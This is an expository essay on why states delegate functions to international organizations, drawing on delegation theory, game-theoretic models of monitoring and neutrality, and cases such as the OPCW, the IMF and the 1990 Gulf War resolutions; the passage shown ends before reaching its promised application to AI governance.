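# Why States Delegate Functions to International Organizations, and What This Predicts for AI Governance

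## What it means for states to delegate to an international organization

An international organization is a permanent body that states set up, with member governments, agreed procedures and its own staff. The United Nations and the World Bank are large examples, but many are far smaller. States founded the first one, a commission to regulate shipping on the Rhine, in 1815, and unions for telegraphs and post followed in 1865 and 1874. *International organization*, a survey of the field by Thompson and Snidal, counts about 80 at the end of the interwar years, over 200 by the 1970s and more than 300 by the early 1990s. Governments can make and keep agreements without such a body, so scholars of international relations have long asked why they sometimes delegate part of the work to one. The question now arises for artificial intelligence too, where governments have to decide which tasks, if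 any, an international body should carry out.

Two disarmament treaties of the 1990s differ in whether they created an organization to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a class of weapons and creates the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a conference of all member states, a smaller executive council and a technical secretariat. Its inspectors can enter a member's territory. The Landmines Convention of 1997 also bans a weapon, but the only body it provides for is a regular meeting of the members (Bradley and Kelley 2008, *The Concept of International Delegation*). If one member suspects another of cheating, the members can vote at that meeting to send a fact-finding mission, but they have to assemble it each time.

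### The choices open to states

A government can always act alone, for instance by destroying its own mines whatever its neighbours do. It can also cooperate directly with other governments, each adjusting its policy in return for adjustments by the rest. Most treaty text only records promises about how the signatories will behave. The first seventy-one articles of the UN convention on migrant workers contain such commitments. The convention then sets up a committee, whose authority each state may accept to a greater or lesser degree, and only this part of the convention involves delegation.

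States that want to meet regularly without founding a formal organization can use an informal intergovernmental organization. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define this as a high-level association of three or more states that share expectations and meet repeatedly but have no treaty or secretariat. The G7 and G20 are familiar examples. Another is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of missile equipment, though they have no legal obligation to do so. To handle administrative work such as booking rooms and circulating papers, members take turns as chair, as in the G20, or borrow help from one government.

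According to Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, the number of informal forums has risen from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while the number of formal organizations has risen only from 320 to 340. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, argue that informal forums attract states because they offer speed, flexibility, close control of information and very little bureaucracy. States that choose a permanent organization therefore do so when an increasingly popular alternative is available.

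If states do found an international organization, they still have to settle how the members will make decisions together and how much to leave to the staff.

### Delegation and pooling

Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006), in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent, who may act on the principal's behalf. In an international organization, the principal is the group of member states and the agent is usually the secretariat, which is the organization's staff. The grant must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it.

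Under that last condition, the United States Congress is not a principal merely because it can remove a president by impeachment, since it did not grant the president's powers. Congress becomes one when it authorizes the president to write environmental regulations and keeps the right to withdraw that authority. Authority that can be revoked may still be hard to revoke, and Bradley and Kelley use two cases to show how much the difficulty depends on what else the grant is tied to. The United States left a stand-alone protocol on consular disputes in 2005 with little trouble, whereas a country that wanted to leave the euro would have to disentangle itself from the monetary policy of the whole European Union.

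Pooling differs from delegation in that states still make the decision themselves, but jointly and under rules, such as majority voting, that remove the single-state veto. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) traces the distinction to writing on the European Community in the early 1990s. It builds on political scientist David Lake's 2007 argument that delegation and pooling expose a state to different kinds of risk. Staff may pursue their own aims when a state delegates, and other governments may outvote it when it pools.

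Governments can give up their vetoes without creating a powerful secretariat. In the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping, governments decide by simple majority, and conventions become binding once two-thirds of the members have ratified them. Its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support to committees of governments. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can take a member state to court, but every government keeps its veto over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has little more than a secretariat, and its members decide everything by consensus. Hooghe and Marks give it a score of zero both for the authority delegated to its secretariat and for the authority its members pool by giving up their vetoes.

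Hooghe and Marks found almost no correlation (0.02) between delegation and pooling across 72 organizations as they stood in 2010. Organizations with many members tended to have more of both. Those with a broad range of policies delegated more but pooled less. The proposed explanation is that someone has to prepare a broad agenda, but such an agenda also affects so much of domestic politics that governments want to keep their vetoes. The scores measure formal rules, not how much a given secretariat does in practice.

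Bradley and Kelley define delegation more broadly. They include pooling, reasoning that a state that accepts majority votes has granted authority to the group, and they don't require the grant to be conditional. This broad definition makes sense for a lawyer asking whether a country's constitution allows some arrangement. It is less useful for explaining why states create a staff, because it puts the UN Security Council, a committee of governments, in the same category as the officials who work for it.

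### What states can hand over

States can delegate very different jobs to an international organization. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight kinds of authority, from research to legislation. They do not rank all eight, but their discussion of what states lose by delegating supports a rough order. These losses of freedom of action, secrecy or domestic control are often called sovereignty costs, though Bradley and Kelley find the term misleading because making binding agreements is itself something that sovereign states do. The table runs from the smallest loss to the largest, and separates monitoring on paper from inspection on the ground because states lose such different amounts under each.

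| Task | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advice | Gather information and publish findings that bind nobody | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses existing research |
| Implementation | Spend money and run agreed programmes | The World Bank finances development projects |
| Monitoring by report | Collect and comment on what states report about themselves | A committee reviews reports under the Convention Against Torture |
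| Agenda-setting | Put proposals before governments that they must consider | Members of the International Labour Organization must bring its conventions before their domestic authorities |
| Regulation | Fill gaps in rules that states have already accepted | The International Accounting Standards Board writes reporting standards that the EU has made mandatory |
| Inspection | Enter a state's territory and check | The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors |
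| Adjudication | Decide disputes, sometimes with direct effect in national courts | National courts in the EU apply rulings of the European Court of Justice |
| Legislation and strong enforcement | Create new obligations without each state's consent, and punish breaches | The UN Security Council issues binding resolutions and imposes sanctions |

The eighth kind, redelegation, is permission to pass a task on, as when the World Health Organization hires charities to work inside a country. It has no fixed place in this order because how much a state gives up depends on the task.

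Even delegations that give up little sovereignty can have consequences for states. The torture committee's comments are not binding, but they drew wide attention in 2006 when it called on the United States to close the Guantanamo Bay detention facility. Delegating legislative authority gives up much more sovereignty, and Bradley and Kelley describe it as relatively rare. The best-known holder of that authority is the Security Council, which is made up of states, so under the narrower definition of delegation, states have pooled this power more than they have delegated it.

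A 2005 dispute over the internet shows a government distinguishing between tasks. A UN working group, set up to investigate and advise, was about to recommend that a new Global Internet Council take over the United States' role in overseeing the body that manages internet domain names. Shortly before the report came out, the United States announced that it would keep that role. The result was a discussion forum with a small secretariat in Geneva.

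The same grant can also require a much larger sacrifice from one state than from another. The Dominican Republic and Iran formally accept the same limits on nuclear weapons from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the Dominican Republic gives up nothing it could or would have done, so the real sacrifice is Iran's. The sacrifice also depends on the subject matter. Bradley and Kelley expect it to be especially large in security, because security bears on the survival of the state. Any ranking by task alone is therefore only a first guess at what a particular government will refuse.

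### Cooperation without a world government

Part of the case for organizations rests on three ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose.

Suppose two neighbouring states are in a prisoner's dilemma, each deciding whether to produce a banned weapon. If both abstain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both produce, each gets 1. If only one produces, it gets 4 and its neighbour gets 0. Each state does better by producing whatever its neighbour does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour abstains and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour produces. Both therefore produce and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both abstained. Signing a treaty does not change the payoffs, since there is no world government to enforce it.

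A coordination problem is different because the hard part is agreeing on a common choice. Suppose two countries want to join their railways at the border. Each would rather use its own gauge, but both prefer either gauge to tracks that do not meet. Once both have laid the same track, neither gains by changing it, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

Governments can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose the two neighbours make the weapons decision every year, and each abstains as long as the other has but produces weapons for good after the first breach. A government that cheats now gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, while one that keeps abstaining gets 3 every year. If a government values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, abstaining is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so abstaining is worth at least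 as much whenever *d* is at least one third. Governments that care enough about the future can therefore cooperate without a higher authority, provided that each finds out what the other has done.

Thompson and Snidal report that theorists in the 1980s expected states to build strong institutions, with monitoring and enforcement, when they faced a prisoner's dilemma, and to need very little organization for coordination problems. The early record fits this prediction only loosely. Telegraphs, post, rail freight, and weights and measures resemble the railway gauge much more than the weapons, yet they were among the first subjects for which states set up formal organizations, some with permanent bureaus.

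### How the question arose

If repeated interaction can sustain cooperation by itself, it is not obvious why states need an organization. Scholars did not pursue this question for a long time, and Martin and Simmons (1998), in *Theories and Empirical Studies of International Institutions*, trace why. After the Second World War, researchers asked practical questions about how well the new organizations did their jobs. In the 1960s they turned to voting patterns in the UN General Assembly, using methods borrowed from the study of American legislatures. Formal organizations then played little part in the Vietnam War, the American decision in 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold, and the rise of the oil exporters' cartel.

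Scholars responded by turning to "regimes", meaning the principles, norms, rules and procedures that shape what states expect of one another in some area, whether or not an organization is involved. Where earlier researchers might have studied how efficiently the World Health Organization vaccinated children, regime scholars studied how a whole set of rules affected behaviour. Martin and Simmons write that this change "demoted" organizations as actors. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, supplied much of the theory, using ideas from microeconomics to explain why states would want such rules. Realists, who hold that power drives world politics, replied that the rules had little effect of their own. In 1998, Martin and Simmons complained that for a decade and a half the debate had too often been reduced to whether institutions mattered.

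Abbott and Snidal (1998) wrote in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* that existing theory did not explain why formal organizations exist or why they take the form they do. They offered an explanation based on two properties, centralization and independence. Centralization means that one stable organization with administrative support carries out collective tasks. Independence means that the organization has authority to act with some autonomy, and often as a neutral, within set limits.

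Scholars explain these organizations in five ways. The first is that a central body saves states the repeated work of gathering information and of reaching and running agreements. The second is that some tasks, such as judging a dispute, are worth more to all sides when a neutral party performs them. The third, principal-agent theory, treats delegation as a bargain in which states weigh what a secretariat can do for them against the difficulty of controlling it. The last two are rivals to these accounts. Realists, as Frederking and Diehl (2015) summarize them in *The Politics of Global Governance*, see organizations as tools of the great powers, while a separate school argues that international bureaucracies have an authority of their own that their founders did not plan.

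## The case that a central body lowers the cost of cooperation

The argument from information and bargaining costs starts with a result in economics that seems to make organizations unnecessary. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that when one person's actions harm another, the two can often settle the matter by bargaining, regardless of who is legally liable. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), illustrates this with a paint factory whose soot dirties a laundry's washing. The laundry could avoid the damage by spending $20,000 on indoor drying, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law allows the pollution, the laundry can pay the factory, say, $15,000 to stop, and both gain. If the law makes the factory liable, the factory spends the $10,000 itself. The soot stops in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

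Governments also harm one another, but they can't rely on similar bargains because world politics meets none of the conditions Coase's result requires: a legal framework that settles who is liable, perfect information, and zero transaction costs. Keohane therefore inverts the theorem, arguing that without institutions, governments will often miss deals that would leave all of them better off. They create regimes because they expect shared rules and procedures to partly make up for the missing conditions.

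### What shared rules save

Transaction costs are the costs of reaching, running and policing an agreement, not of doing what it requires. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives the example of two states that agree to build a dam. The costs of negotiating and administering the agreement are transaction costs, but the cost of building the dam is not.

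Regimes make cooperation easier partly through economies of scale. Once governments have settled the general rules for trade, they don't have to renegotiate them for each product, so each further agreement takes less work than it would alone. Grouping issues together also makes it easier to trade concessions. A ministry that handles a whole group of issues can accept a loss on one for a gain on another, whereas if each issue had its own ministry, the one that lost from a concession would have a reason to block the deal.

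Keohane considers information even more important. He compares governments to buyers of used cars, who cannot tell a good car from a bad one and so refuse some deals that would have suited both sides. Governments likewise find it hard to tell whether a partner intends to keep a promise, or will be able to if conditions worsen. Regimes help by setting standards against which governments can judge one another's conduct, and a secretariat can give every member the same unbiased information. By the same reasoning, a government that outsiders can see into has an easier time convincing them that it means what it promises, though American officials often complained that their government leaked.

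The third part of the argument concerns breaches. Governments can retaliate, but retaliation also hurts the government that carries it out, and each victim may hope another will do it. When Keohane wrote, members of the postwar General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and to little effect. Damage to reputation works better because it hurts only the violator. For example, a government under pressure to restrict imports of nuts and bolts may refuse because it wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors. Reputation only deters a breach if other countries would find out about it, so this argument depends on the information argument.

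The same costs help explain why regimes last. Because a new regime is hard to negotiate, governments may keep an imperfect one rather than risk having none. The organizations at the centre of the trade and monetary regimes outlasted the American dominance that produced them. Governments can also use regimes to pursue narrow interests, so Keohane does not conclude that regimes are good for the world as a whole.

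### From rules to organizations

Most of this explains why states want rules, and a treaty with regular meetings could supply many of them. Keohane himself describes regimes as decentralized, because the members have to apply any sanctions. The political scientist Charles Glaser asked why monitoring in particular had to be central. Governments can already use their diplomats and intelligence services to watch one another.

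Abbott and Snidal drew their answer from Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. When a task requires many such deals, it can be cheaper to hire people and direct their work. Similarly, states can deal with one another directly when their business is simple or occasional, but a standing organization may handle complicated and continuing business more efficiently.

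Unlike a manager, who can give orders to employees, a secretariat can rarely give orders to governments. The comparison with a firm therefore fits an organization's own work better than its power over its members. Abbott and Snidal distinguish several kinds of work that benefit from centralization.

A central body can support negotiations. GATT gave governments a standing forum and a secretariat for successive rounds of trade talks, so they did not have to set up a new conference with new procedures each time. Governments also used the rounds to plan larger changes, including the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT's loose arrangements in 1995.

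A central body can also pool money and risk, as the World Bank does. Its members pay in only a small part of the capital they pledge, and the Bank can call on the rest if it needs it. That backing lets the Bank borrow cheaply and lend to many countries. A government that made the same loans alone would bear the whole loss when a borrower defaulted, and would need its own specialists to assess each project.

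Joint production is the form of cooperation that most resembles Coase's firm. Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to do research on a scale that was hard for any of them to afford alone. They needed a single site, a common budget and teams of scientists under one management. They could not divide the work and exchange the results, because a particle accelerator only works as a whole.

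Finally, organizations work out technical norms that a treaty leaves open. The governments that signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 could not foresee every rule civil aviation would need, so they created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council adopts detailed standards as technology changes. The council consists of states, so governments have pooled the final decision, while the organization centralizes the technical work behind it. A country that cannot follow a standard has to notify the others of the difference.

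These cases show why states might want an organization even if nobody cheats. CERN would still need a laboratory even if its members trusted one another completely. However, the cases do not answer Glaser, because none of them depends on monitoring.

### A judge who could not punish

A model of medieval trade is a stronger argument for keeping information in one place. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how merchants could trust strangers from distant towns when no state could pursue a cheat who had left. Merchants had developed their own commercial code, the law merchant. Private judges applied it but had little power to make anyone pay.

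The model starts with merchants who know how everyone has behaved. They don't need a judge, even if they rarely meet the same partner twice. If a merchant cheats, his next partner punishes him on behalf of the community, and a partner who fails to do so is punished in turn.

Milgrom and colleagues then remove this knowledge by assuming that each merchant knows only about his own past deals and never meets the same partner again. Future partners won't learn how a merchant behaved, so every merchant cheats.

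Adding a judge who keeps records restores honest trade. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has ever failed to pay damages. If both records are clean, they trade honestly. A cheated merchant can complain to the judge, but only if he paid for the check. The judge then awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal, and future partners will not trade honestly with him.

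The damages have to be high enough to deter cheating and to make complaining worthwhile, but low enough that a cheat would rather pay than lose his future trade. In one of the paper's numerical cases, an honest deal earns a merchant 1 and cheating earns him 7. A check costs one third, a complaint costs 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. Damages of 6 cancel the cheat's extra gain and give the victim 3, which just covers the complaint. Future honest trade is worth two thirds a round after the cost of the check. If merchants value each round at 0.9 of the one before, this adds up to 6, so the cheat is just willing to pay.

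When the system works, nobody cheats, so there are no complaints or damages to pay for, and the only running cost is checking with the judge. Without the judge, a merchant would have to trace a stranger's earlier partners and question each of them, whereas the judge only has to report whether the stranger has unpaid damages. Milgrom and colleagues had no data to prove that this was the cheapest possible arrangement, but they argued that any system based on reputation involves information costs of this kind.

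The lesson for states is that a central body without police can still make reputation effective. The comparison is weakest in the model's assumption that merchants never meet again, because fewer than 200 states deal with one another constantly and already know a good deal about each other's conduct. The judge also depends on complaints. Merchants can complain because they know when a partner has cheated them, but when a government secretly builds a weapon, other governments may not know enough to complain.

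The history behind the model is also disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, re-examined the trade fairs that had helped inspire it and found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. This doesn't affect the model's mathematics, but it means the fairs are not evidence that a record-keeper is enough without a government to back it. States are in that position because they have no government above them.

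### What better detection is worth

Inspectors can look for breaches that no victim has noticed. To see how much this helps, suppose that the reward for cheating in the earlier example of two neighbours and a banned weapon rises from 4 to 5, while the other payoffs stay the same. Each government detects its neighbour's cheating with probability *p* each year, and after detection both produce the weapon every year from then on.

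A government that cheats gains 2 this year, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If its neighbour finds out, it loses 2 in every later year, because it gets 1 instead of 3. With *d* as before, those losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). They occur only with probability *p*, so abstaining is worth at least as much as cheating when

2 ≤ *p* × 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which rearranges to *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat every year until its neighbour finds out. If *p* is 0.25, cooperation requires *d* to be at least 0.80. Raising *p* to 0.6 lowers the threshold to 0.625. Two governments with a *d* of 0.7 would therefore produce weapons under weak monitoring and abstain under strong monitoring, even if the inspectors had no power to punish anyone. Each government would get 3 a year instead of 1, so stronger monitoring is worth 2 a year to each, before the cost of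 the inspectors.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would end cooperation between honest governments. It also assumes that both sides believe the reports, and securing that trust is one reason to have a neutral body. Finally, it assumes that a government cannot tell from its own losses that its neighbour has cheated, which is reasonable for a hidden weapon but not for a tariff.

Two rich neighbours might raise *p* just as well with their own satellites as with a central monitor, but centralization matters more as the number of states grows. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and if every pair arranges its own monitoring, they will duplicate much of the work. If all 50 deal with a central body instead, they need only 50 links, and a single inspection can inform all the other members.

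Even so, many treaties with large memberships have no central inspectors. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that whether a treaty has them depends on whether the victims of a breach can easily tell that someone has harmed them and who did it, and on whether their own governments want to protect them.

States centralize monitoring most when governments want protection against breaches that victims cannot easily detect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one example, because the potential victims are states and a weapons programme is easy to hide. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is another, because creditor governments want to know whether borrowers are meeting their loan conditions. IMF staff visit a member's capital, study its economy and report to the executive directors.

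Trade is different because exporters notice quickly when a foreign government blocks their goods. They complain to their own government, which can bring a case to the WTO, so the WTO has much less need to look for breaches itself. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened, but the offender is usually their own government, so private groups carry much of the information abroad.

Environmental treaties often suffer from both problems. People may not know who polluted their air or depleted their fish, and governments that want to stop foreign pollution may also want to shield their own industries. Dai cites an American government survey of seven environmental treaties, in which only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. Private groups do some of the monitoring, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan, but they do not check every country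 systematically.

This partly answers Glaser. Monitoring does not have to be centralized, and for trade it mostly isn't. Dai acknowledges that states could monitor one another even when breaches are hard to see. The reason to prefer a treaty organization is that it becomes more efficient as membership grows, so the case for one is weaker in an agreement among two or three powerful states.

### When states should centralize more

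Koremenos and colleagues turned this reasoning into four predictions about centralization, a term that covers everything from collecting statistics to enforcing rules. They call the predictions conjectures because they did not derive them formally. Each describes the effect of changing one condition while the others stay the same.

They expect more centralization when states are less certain how others are behaving. The main reason, as the inspection example shows, is that states cannot reward or punish conduct they do not see. A central body can also help them interpret what they do see. A government that breaks a trade rule may be cheating, reacting to an emergency or answering someone else's breach, and mistaking one for another could start a cycle of retaliation. The WTO reduces this risk by requiring governments to get authorization before they retaliate. A state that opens its nuclear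 sites to inspectors can also reveal something about its intentions before they have found anything.

The second prediction concerns uncertainty about the state of the world, meaning the consequences of what states do. A government may trust its partners completely and still not know how a policy will affect the economy or the climate. Research is expensive, and many countries can use the same findings, so they save money by gathering information together. International economic organizations have large research staffs partly for this reason. Governments sometimes have an interest in withholding or distorting what they know. A common body cannot remove that motive, but it can organize the exchange of information in ways that make useful communication more likely.

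Centralization should also increase with the number of states involved. A central body replaces many separate negotiations, and it can divide up joint work so that members do not duplicate it, as NATO's command structure does. Punishment is also harder in larger groups. If only the injured state responds to a breach, the penalty may be too small to deter breaches, but for all members to respond, they must all know what happened. The political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a "director" who collects and passes on this information. The International Coffee Organization did something similar when it combined importing countries' reports on how much coffee each exporter had shipped.

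Large numbers and uncertainty make each other's effects worse. In theory a large group can cooperate without a central body, but even a little uncertainty about who has contributed makes this much harder. Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee show that a headquarters can sustain more cooperation by monitoring members and excluding those who do not contribute, a result Koremenos and colleagues use to support their case.

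The last prediction is that centralization increases with the severity of the enforcement problem, meaning the strength of the incentive to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues propose measuring severity by the lowest *d* at which cooperation survives. In the weapons example, with a detection probability of 0.6, that value is about 0.45 when the payoff from cheating is 4 and 0.625 when it is 5. As the incentive to cheat grows, concern for the future may no longer be enough to sustain cooperation, and states may gain by letting a third party judge disputes and enforce the result.

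Governments rarely give a central body strong powers of coercion, but weaker forms of centralization can help. The World Bank has leverage over poorer states because it can withhold money. States usually follow WTO rulings, even though the organization cannot enforce them, because defiance would damage their reputation. Under the 1998 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, national courts punish companies that bribe foreign officials, while a central inspection system checks that each state is policing its own firms. But in a model by Edward Schwartz and Michael Tomz, where a central authority can expel members who shirk, strengthening that authority does not always make it more valuable.

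The fourth prediction also has a problem that affects the others less. The incentive to cheat may be strongest in security, where states also have the most to lose by giving an outside body access or authority. The same condition can therefore make a central body more valuable and states more reluctant to create one. The prediction leaves out this reluctance by holding everything else constant, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors has to consider what it could lose.

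Koremenos and colleagues recognize that states "view centralization warily". Governments worry that a bureaucracy will waste money and, more seriously, expand its authority over time. Because governments dislike risk, these fears may keep the overall level of centralization low even where all four conditions favour it. The conjectures therefore predict whether states will centralize more or less as conditions change, not how much authority they will grant. A weak secretariat in a highly uncertain field does not refute them, since it might have been weaker still without the uncertainty. A fair test must compare agreements that differ in these conditions but are otherwise alike.

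## The case for a neutral and independent body

An organization could save its members time and money while doing exactly what they told it to do. Many organizations have more freedom than that, which is harder to explain because each government loses some control. Strong states' support is the most puzzling, since they can often get what they want alone. Abbott and Snidal argue that an outsider can do some tasks better than even a strong state can.

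### Tasks that need an outsider

Governments tend to distrust drafts from a rival, and may reject terms they would have accepted from someone with less at stake. An independent official can therefore help by proposing terms. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, did this in the 1987 talks on protecting the ozone layer. The United States and the European Community disagreed about how fast to cut ozone-destroying chemicals, so Tolba called the main delegations into small meetings and pressed them to accept a compromise. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol that September.

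People also distrust facts that come from an interested party. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* cites a January 2003 poll from Canada, one of the United States' closest allies, taken while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Two-thirds of respondents said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

A neutral body can also hold assets that neither side would leave with the other. In the mid-1990s, UN sanctions stopped Iraq from exporting oil freely, and Iraqis were short of food and medicine. The American government did not trust Saddam Hussein with the oil money, and he would almost certainly not have let the Americans hold it. From 1996, Iraq could sell oil if buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, which released the money for approved purchases and war reparations. Saddam's government still collected kickbacks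 from suppliers, so the UN's control was far from complete.

Sharing out scarce goods causes similar trouble. If rich countries had to agree case by case on who should receive cheap development loans, each could push for its own allies and former colonies. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries instead divides its money largely by a formula based on population, income and the staff's rating of each government's policies. Donors can still argue about the formula, but they do this far less often than they would argue about individual loans.

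In arbitration, the outsider's decision binds both sides. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing a photographer, and New Zealand imprisoned two of them. France wanted them back, but New Zealand could not be seen to give in. In 1986 both governments agreed to accept a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, who told France to apologize and pay $7 million, and New Zealand to transfer the agents to a French military base in the Pacific for three years. Each government could tell its voters that it had not conceded these terms to the other. France brought both agents home before the three years were up.

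Abbott and Snidal call their last function "laundering". An act that would be unacceptable from another state may be acceptable from an independent organization. In 1976 the US Treasury wanted Britain to cut public spending. A British government could hardly have taken such an instruction from Washington, but it accepted cuts as a condition of a $3.9 billion loan from the IMF, which sets conditions for other borrowers too. Laundering can suit both sides, since the state that wants the policy avoids resentment and the borrower can blame the IMF. It also makes responsibility for a policy harder for voters to trace.

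Members can still ignore an organization, cut its budget or close it, and strong members have the most power to do so. Abbott and Snidal argue that a strong state that interferes too much destroys what it wanted from the organization. If American officials had openly dictated the terms of Britain's loan, the IMF could not have served as a buffer between the two governments. A strong state therefore has its own reasons to hold back, though it may still interfere when it expects nobody to notice or when the immediate stakes are high enough.

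### What a neutral report is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief after new evidence, shows how much neutrality can matter. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that a certain country is violating a treaty. An inspector with no stake in the matter reports a violation in 90% of cases where there is one, and in 5% of cases where there is none. If the inspector reports a violation, the chance that it is real becomes

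(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%.

Now suppose the accusation comes from the country's rival, which accuses it in 95% of cases where there is a violation and in 60% of cases where there is none. The same calculation puts the probability of a violation at 0.19 / 0.67, or about 28%. The rival misses fewer violations than the inspector does, but other governments discount its accusation because it would probably have made one even if there were no violation.

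If those governments will join sanctions only when they think a violation is more likely than not, the rival cannot persuade them even when it is right. It might show them its evidence, but that could expose its spies or satellites. A powerful state with excellent intelligence can therefore gain from an inspector who knows no more than it does.

The example also shows that interference has a limit. Suppose the powerful state pressures the inspector to accuse its enemies, and false reports become more common. Once the inspector reports a violation in more than 22.5% of innocent cases, an accusation no longer raises the other governments' belief that a violation occurred above 50%. They then stay out, and the powerful state loses the support it was trying to secure.

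A biased source can still be informative when it goes against its bias. If the rival makes no accusation, the chance of a violation falls to about 3.0%, almost as low as the 2.6% when the inspector reports no violation. But the rival stays silent in only a third of cases, while the inspector reports no violation in more than three-quarters.

### Why the United States went to the Security Council

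Thompson uses similar reasoning to explain why powerful states seek the UN Security Council's approval before they use force. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States needed little military help. Most of the troops and equipment were American, and the coalition was in some ways a burden. Yet the United States attacked only after the Council had passed twelve resolutions. Thompson argues that the United States wanted to inform two audiences abroad.

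One audience was other governments, which understood the military situation but did not know what the United States intended. Arab leaders feared that it wanted to dominate the region, and a Soviet official complained that nothing guaranteed American troops would leave Saudi Arabia afterwards. The United States could promise that it wanted only to free Kuwait, but a government with larger ambitions would have made the same promise.

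Going to the Council made it more convincing that the United States had limited aims, because doing so restricted what it could do, took a great deal of bargaining, caused delay and exposed its conduct to scrutiny. A government that meant to conquer Iraq would have been less willing to accept these burdens. After the Council imposed an embargo on 6 August, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to begin stopping ships at once, but the Americans let ships through until a second resolution on 25 August allowed force. When the United States sought approval for the war itself, the Soviet Union and France insisted on giving Iraq more time to withdraw, and the Council set a deadline of 15 January.

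President George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed. Stopping short hurt him politically at home, where polls before the war had shown a strong desire to remove Saddam. But Bush had other reasons to stop, including the burden of an occupation and fear of a power vacuum in the region, so his restraint only partly supports Thompson's argument.

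The second audience was the public in other countries. Most people have little reason to study a distant conflict, but they can use the approval of a body with varied interests as a shortcut. Thompson takes this idea from research on committees in the US Congress. A committee with diverse and representative views gives the full chamber more information than one made up of enthusiasts. A "coalition of the willing" resembles the second kind, because only states that already favour the war join it. Approval by the fifteen-member Security Council requires nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. In 1990 its members included the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, Yemen and Malaysia, so its approval was much less certain than a coalition's.

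French President François Mitterrand believed that international law already permitted the war, but he told the US Secretary of State that he needed a resolution anyway. "Fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers," he said. By November, every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made the Council's approval a condition of supporting an attack. Almost forty countries eventually sent personnel, and foreign governments gave the United States $54 billion.

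In a January 2003 poll, 19% of Europeans supported the Iraq war, which the Council did not authorize, compared with about 70% of western Europeans who supported intervention in 1990. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because Iraq had just invaded a neighbour in 1990. Gallup International provides more useful evidence because it asked people about the same war with and without UN approval. Support was 30 to 50 percent higher with approval in most EU countries and 56 percent higher in Australia. The question was hypothetical, but the answers are consistent with what Thompson expects.

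They do not show why approval mattered. People may have taken it as information about the war, or they may have thought it right to support what the Council had approved. Thompson favours the first explanation, partly because many Europeans supported the war without wanting to take part. In France, 75% approved of using force but only 42% of French participation. He also read 325 pages of speeches from the Council's main debates on Iraq and found only one that used the words "legitimate" or "legitimacy" approvingly of the Council or its resolutions.

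Neither finding settles the matter. People can think a war is right and still not want their own soldiers to die in it. Speakers also repeatedly described the resolutions as the will of the international community, which is an appeal to legitimacy even without the word. Thompson himself thinks the public probably responds to both.

Delegation also has limits as a way to improve what states know about one another. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme 2023) models states that want to coordinate their policies but would each like the result to be close to their own preference, which gives each a reason to misrepresent what it wants. Delegating to an organization improves coordination, but it also makes states spend more on costly signals. In the model, states delegate only when their aims are already fairly similar and they are not very uncertain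 about one another's preferences. An organization may therefore be least attractive to states that have little knowledge of one another and little mutual trust.

### Delegating in order to bind oneself

Thompson distinguishes between a state showing its intentions and binding itself to them. The United States also went to the Council before the 2003 war, failed to get approval and invaded anyway, so the Council could not hold it to a course it no longer wanted. Other scholars think governments do delegate to bind themselves, at least where breaking away would have serious consequences.

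Suppose the members of the European Union promise not to subsidize their steelmakers. Each may be sincere, but a government facing an election will want to save a failing plant. Every government knows this, so none can rely on the others' promises, and all have a reason to keep subsidies ready. The promises are easier to believe if the European Commission, which does not need the steelworkers' votes, can forbid subsidies. A government may then gain by giving up its power to make exceptions, because the others give up theirs too.

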